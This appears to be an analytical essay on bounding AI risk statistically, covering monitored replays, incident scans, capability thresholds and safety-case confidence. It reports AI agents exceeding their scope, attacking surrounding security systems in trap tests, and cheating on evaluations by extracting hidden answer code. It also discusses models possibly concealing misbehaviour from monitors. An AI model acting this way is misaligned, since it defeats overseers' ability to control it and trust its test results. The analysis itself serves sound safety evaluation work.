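Suppose the developer replays 600,000 tasks, drawn at random from last month's use, in a closed environment. A monitor flags possible violations, and people review the flags and confirm none. By the rule of three, the rate of violations that this process would detect is at most 5 per million tasks, with 95 per cent confidence. To measure what the monitor misses, the developer plants 200 violations in the logs, and the monitor catches 180. With 95 per cent confidence, it catches at least 85 per cent of such violations, so the bound on the true rate rises to 5/0.85, or 5.9 per million. Each of the two estimates has up to a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, so confidence in the final bound is at least 90 per cent.

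| Entry | For this claim |
|---|---|
| Quantity | number of tasks, in the next million, in which the agent exceeds its scope; retrying a rejected command counts |
| Surrogate | upper bound on the rate in replayed tasks, corrected for missed violations |
| Side of error | too low at most 10 per cent of the time, if the assumptions hold |
| Assumptions | the mix of tasks stays the same; tasks are independent; real violations are no harder to detect than planted ones; the agent behaves in replay as it does in use |
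| Data | no confirmed violations in 600,000 tasks; 180 of 200 planted violations caught |
| Strongest statement | with 90 per cent confidence, the rate is at most 5.9 per million; at that rate, the chance of fewer than ten violations in a million tasks is 92 per cent |
| What would overturn it | three violations in the first 100,000 deployed tasks; a kind of violation that the monitor can't detect; a change to the model or its tools |

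At a rate of 5.9 violations per million tasks, the chance of three violations in the first 100,000 tasks would be only about 2 per cent, so the developer can commit in advance to withdrawing the claim if that happens.

The statement in the table is weaker than the original claim and depends heavily on two of the assumptions. If risky tasks become twice as common, the bound doubles to 11.8 per million, and at that rate the chance of fewer than ten violations is 26 per cent. The independence assumption matters even more. If violations come in groups of ten because one agent leaves instructions that others follow, as happened in AISI's tests, a single such incident would make the claim false. The clean replay is compatible with five incidents per million tasks, and at that rate the chance of having none is below 1 per cent.

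A real search for violations had similar gaps. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) updates the review of about 141,000 test runs that had found three break-ins. That review had missed a set of transcripts from runs that also turned out to have internet access. Anthropic found a fourth incident in them while assembling material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts. A first stage flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the scan found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

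Four incidents in 481 million runs is about 8 per billion, far below the rate in the worked claim. But, as in the first review, many of the runs may have given the agent no opportunity to break in, and the count leaves out less serious violations. Finding the four known incidents again is weak evidence that the scan misses few incidents, because a scan that caught only half of them would still find all four about one time in 16.

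Developers often publish comparisons instead of rates. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes the model as much less likely than recent models to act outside the boundaries it was given, and acknowledges that the tests have limits. The comparison is useful, but it doesn't bound the rate. If one agent exceeds its scope once in 1,000 tasks, an agent that does so a tenth as often will still do so 100 times in a million tasks, on average.

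### "Cannot rule out"

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that OpenAI could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. A model is at this level if, without human help, it can either find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and write working attacks on them, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

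"Cannot rule out" means that OpenAI had failed to confirm the claim "below Critical". Taken literally, it applies to almost any capable model, since failed attempts never fully show that a model can't do something. OpenAI must have meant that the evidence no longer gave good reason to believe that Astra was below the threshold. The announcement would have been easier to check if OpenAI had stated what evidence would have ruled out the Critical level. But OpenAI handled the uncertainty well by pausing internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security controls, without waiting for proof that the model was dangerous.

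By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra did meet the threshold. Astra had scored 100 per cent on a public test of writing attacks for known flaws. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 recent ones, and Astra used two previously unknown flaws while solving it. In tests led by experts, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and gained full control of an operating system from an ordinary account. These successes are certificates of the capability. Generalising from a browser and an operating system to "many" critical systems requires judgement, but a mistake here would lead only to unnecessary precautions.

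OpenAI's other main claim is that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", and a mistake there would be more serious. The evidence includes a test in which Astra refused 91.5 per cent of disguised requests for forbidden cyber help, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Classifiers and account monitoring should stop some of the remaining 8.5 per cent, but OpenAI doesn't give a figure for all the safeguards combined.

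OpenAI also set traps to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56 per cent of the tests and Astra in none. OpenAI doesn't state the number of tests, so the result gives no upper bound on Astra's rate. If there had been 100 independent tests, the bound would be 3 per cent.

### Three time horizons for one model

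A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure it for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The result depended on how METR scored such attempts:

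| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| counts as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| counts as success | over 270 hours | none given |

All three figures come from the same runs, but the highest is about 24 times the lowest. A confidence interval covers chance variation under one scoring rule, so it doesn't show how much the estimate depends on the rule. The other two estimates fall outside the interval for the standard rule.

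How to score cheating depends on the claim. Counting it as failure is reasonable for a claim about how much honest work the model can do. For a claim that the model's capability is below a danger threshold, that rule could underestimate capability, because a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it properly. Counting every cheat as a success avoids this error but produces a figure beyond the range that METR's tasks can reliably measure.

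METR considers none of the three figures robust. It instead used other test scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research. In Alzahrani's terms, the time horizon is unresolved, and the conclusion about automated research rests on separate evidence with its own assumptions. METR also disclosed that OpenAI had to approve the post, but says it changed no conclusions as a result.

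METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's open misconduct partly reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also detect worse tendencies. If later models misbehaved much less, METR could become more worried, since they might have learned to avoid detection. Astra's clean result in the traps could therefore reflect either good behaviour or concealment. A developer who relies on such a result should specify in advance what evidence would distinguish the two. METR says that testing before release can't settle this without deep access to the developer's internal systems.

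### "Low" risk from misalignment

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low and refers to Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) for the argument. That report mainly concerns Mythos 5 and an unreleased "Model 2", so the rating for Opus 5.5, which came out in September, also assumes that the argument applies to a newer model.

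The Risk Report divides the argument into eight claims and grades most of them in words. One claim is that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour in general, and unknown to Anthropic, is "very unlikely". Of the four narrower claims that support it, two grade such misalignment as "unlikely" and two as only "somewhat unlikely", so the overall grade is stronger than any of the four supporting grades. This is reasonable if the four lines of evidence are sufficiently independent.

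Suppose, for illustration, that "unlikely" means 15 per cent and "somewhat unlikely" means 30 per cent, with each line of evidence starting from even odds. If the four lines are independent, together they reduce the probability to 0.6 per cent. If the other three add nothing to the strongest, the probability is 15 per cent. But another of the eight claims is that models are unlikely to be good at misbehaving undetected, and if that is wrong, all four lines could fail together. A 10 per cent chance that all four are worthless for this reason would raise the 0.6 per cent to 5.5 per cent. Anthropic lists the possibility that models have stronger hidden capabilities than it believes as a limitation of its argument.

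Outside reviewers have examined parts of these arguments with different amounts of access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR using only the report, and they call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed it but removed nothing. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, sums up that METR questions the method but affirms that the risk is low.

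A reviewer can accept a conclusion without accepting everything offered to support it. In February, Anthropic rated the risk from AI automating research and development as very low. In *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR found that the report did not adequately support that conclusion. For the August report, METR also saw extensive unpublished data. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk was low in July, but considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

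For Opus 5.5, Anthropic reports that its measures "do not show" a sustained doubling of the pace of development due to AI. This is a weaker claim than saying that no doubling has occurred. Measuring the speedup requires comparing the actual pace with the pace Anthropic would have had without AI, which nobody can observe.

### Confidence in the whole argument

Suppose a safety case rests on ten premises and an assessor is 95 per cent confident in each. If the premises are independent, the chance that all of them are true is 60 per cent. Without assuming independence, the assessor can say only that it is between 50 and 95 per cent. If the premises together imply the conclusion, the assessor can use 50 per cent as a conservative estimate of confidence in the conclusion, because it may still be true when a premise is false.

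In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), Barrett, Fox and colleagues tried to quantify confidence in a safety case for the claim that a model is not capable enough to help with cyber attacks. They found this hard, but the attempt helped to improve the argument. To make estimates easier to reproduce, they had language models play a panel of experts who give probabilities, read one another's reasons and revise their estimates. The panel makes the reasoning visible, but agreement within it, as within an ensemble, is weak evidence of accuracy.

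Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway were more sceptical in *An investigation of proposed techniques for quantifying confidence in assurance arguments* (2017). They reviewed published methods for calculating confidence in safety arguments and showed that they can give implausible results. Supporters had usually offered a worked example with a sensible answer as evidence, rather than a controlled experiment or a comparison with past cases. Graydon and Holloway concluded that the methods need more validation before anyone relies on them to approve a critical system.

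### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers build the safety case around a formal guarantee. This requires a world model, which describes mathematically how an AI system affects its surroundings, and a specification of which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a certificate that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or that the probability of a violation is below some bound. Bengio and colleagues try to supply part of this with their guardrail, which uses a set of hypotheses as the world model.

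A certificate of this kind would fill in most of the record, since it would state the quantity, the assumptions and the side of error, and anyone could rerun the check. Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) objects that a proof concerns symbols, while the threats people worry about most involve bodies, societies and machines too complicated to model accurately. He argues that even with a good model, nobody could measure the state of the world precisely enough to apply it.

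Supporters can reply that a world model doesn't have to be accurate in every detail if it allows for everything that might happen. That works for a braking controller, but for an agent that persuades people or designs molecules, a model that broad might allow almost any outcome, so the verifier couldn't certify anything.

Doubt about the world model also limits how much a strong proof can achieve. Suppose a certificate bounds the probability of harm at one in a billion, but there is a 1 per cent chance that the model omits an important route to harm. If nothing bounds the probability of harm in that case, the overall bound is about 1 per cent, and would still be about 1 per cent if the certificate's bound were one in a trillion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg made this point about scientific risk estimates in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). For a guaranteed system, the evidence for the world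 model may therefore need more scrutiny than the proof.

### What regulators ask for

OpenAI has published a governance framework that covers California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and the EU AI Act. The Californian law defines catastrophic risk partly by the size of the harm from a single incident, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. It requires large developers to publish how they set and assess thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but it doesn't set a maximum probability of catastrophe.

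The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025), which companies can sign to help show compliance, calls for developers to estimate both the probability and the severity of harm. The estimates may be qualitative, so "unlikely" is an acceptable probability, and a developer can satisfy the code without making a numerical threshold claim about harm.

### Numbers that rest on judgement

Words like "low" and "unlikely" hide disagreement. In 1951, American intelligence analysts agreed to describe a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia as a "serious possibility". One of them, Sherman Kent, then asked his colleagues what odds they had in mind, and the answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent. Two reviewers who both accept that a risk is "low" may likewise disagree about its probability by a factor of ten or more.

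A number makes such disagreement visible and lets other people test whether the parts of an argument are consistent. It also lets them check the forecaster's accuracy later. Catastrophes are too rare for this check, but an assessor can forecast related events, such as how many violations a monitor will confirm next quarter, and compare the forecasts with the results.

The main objection to using judged numbers in a safety case is that readers soon mistake them for measured ones. A summary can include an expert's guess of 0.5 per cent without the reasons for it, and a regulator can then base a decision on that figure. A developer who has to show a risk below 1 per cent can also adjust a few judgements until the total falls below that limit, and nobody could prove any single adjustment wrong.

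These objections apply less to a range that is clearly labelled as judgement. Suppose experts put the chance that an agent can hide its violations from a monitor at between 1 and 20 per cent. If the developer would restrict the agent's access even at 1 per cent, the range is precise enough. If the developer would restrict access only at 5 per cent or more, it needs better evidence, and a single estimate of 4 per cent would conceal that need.
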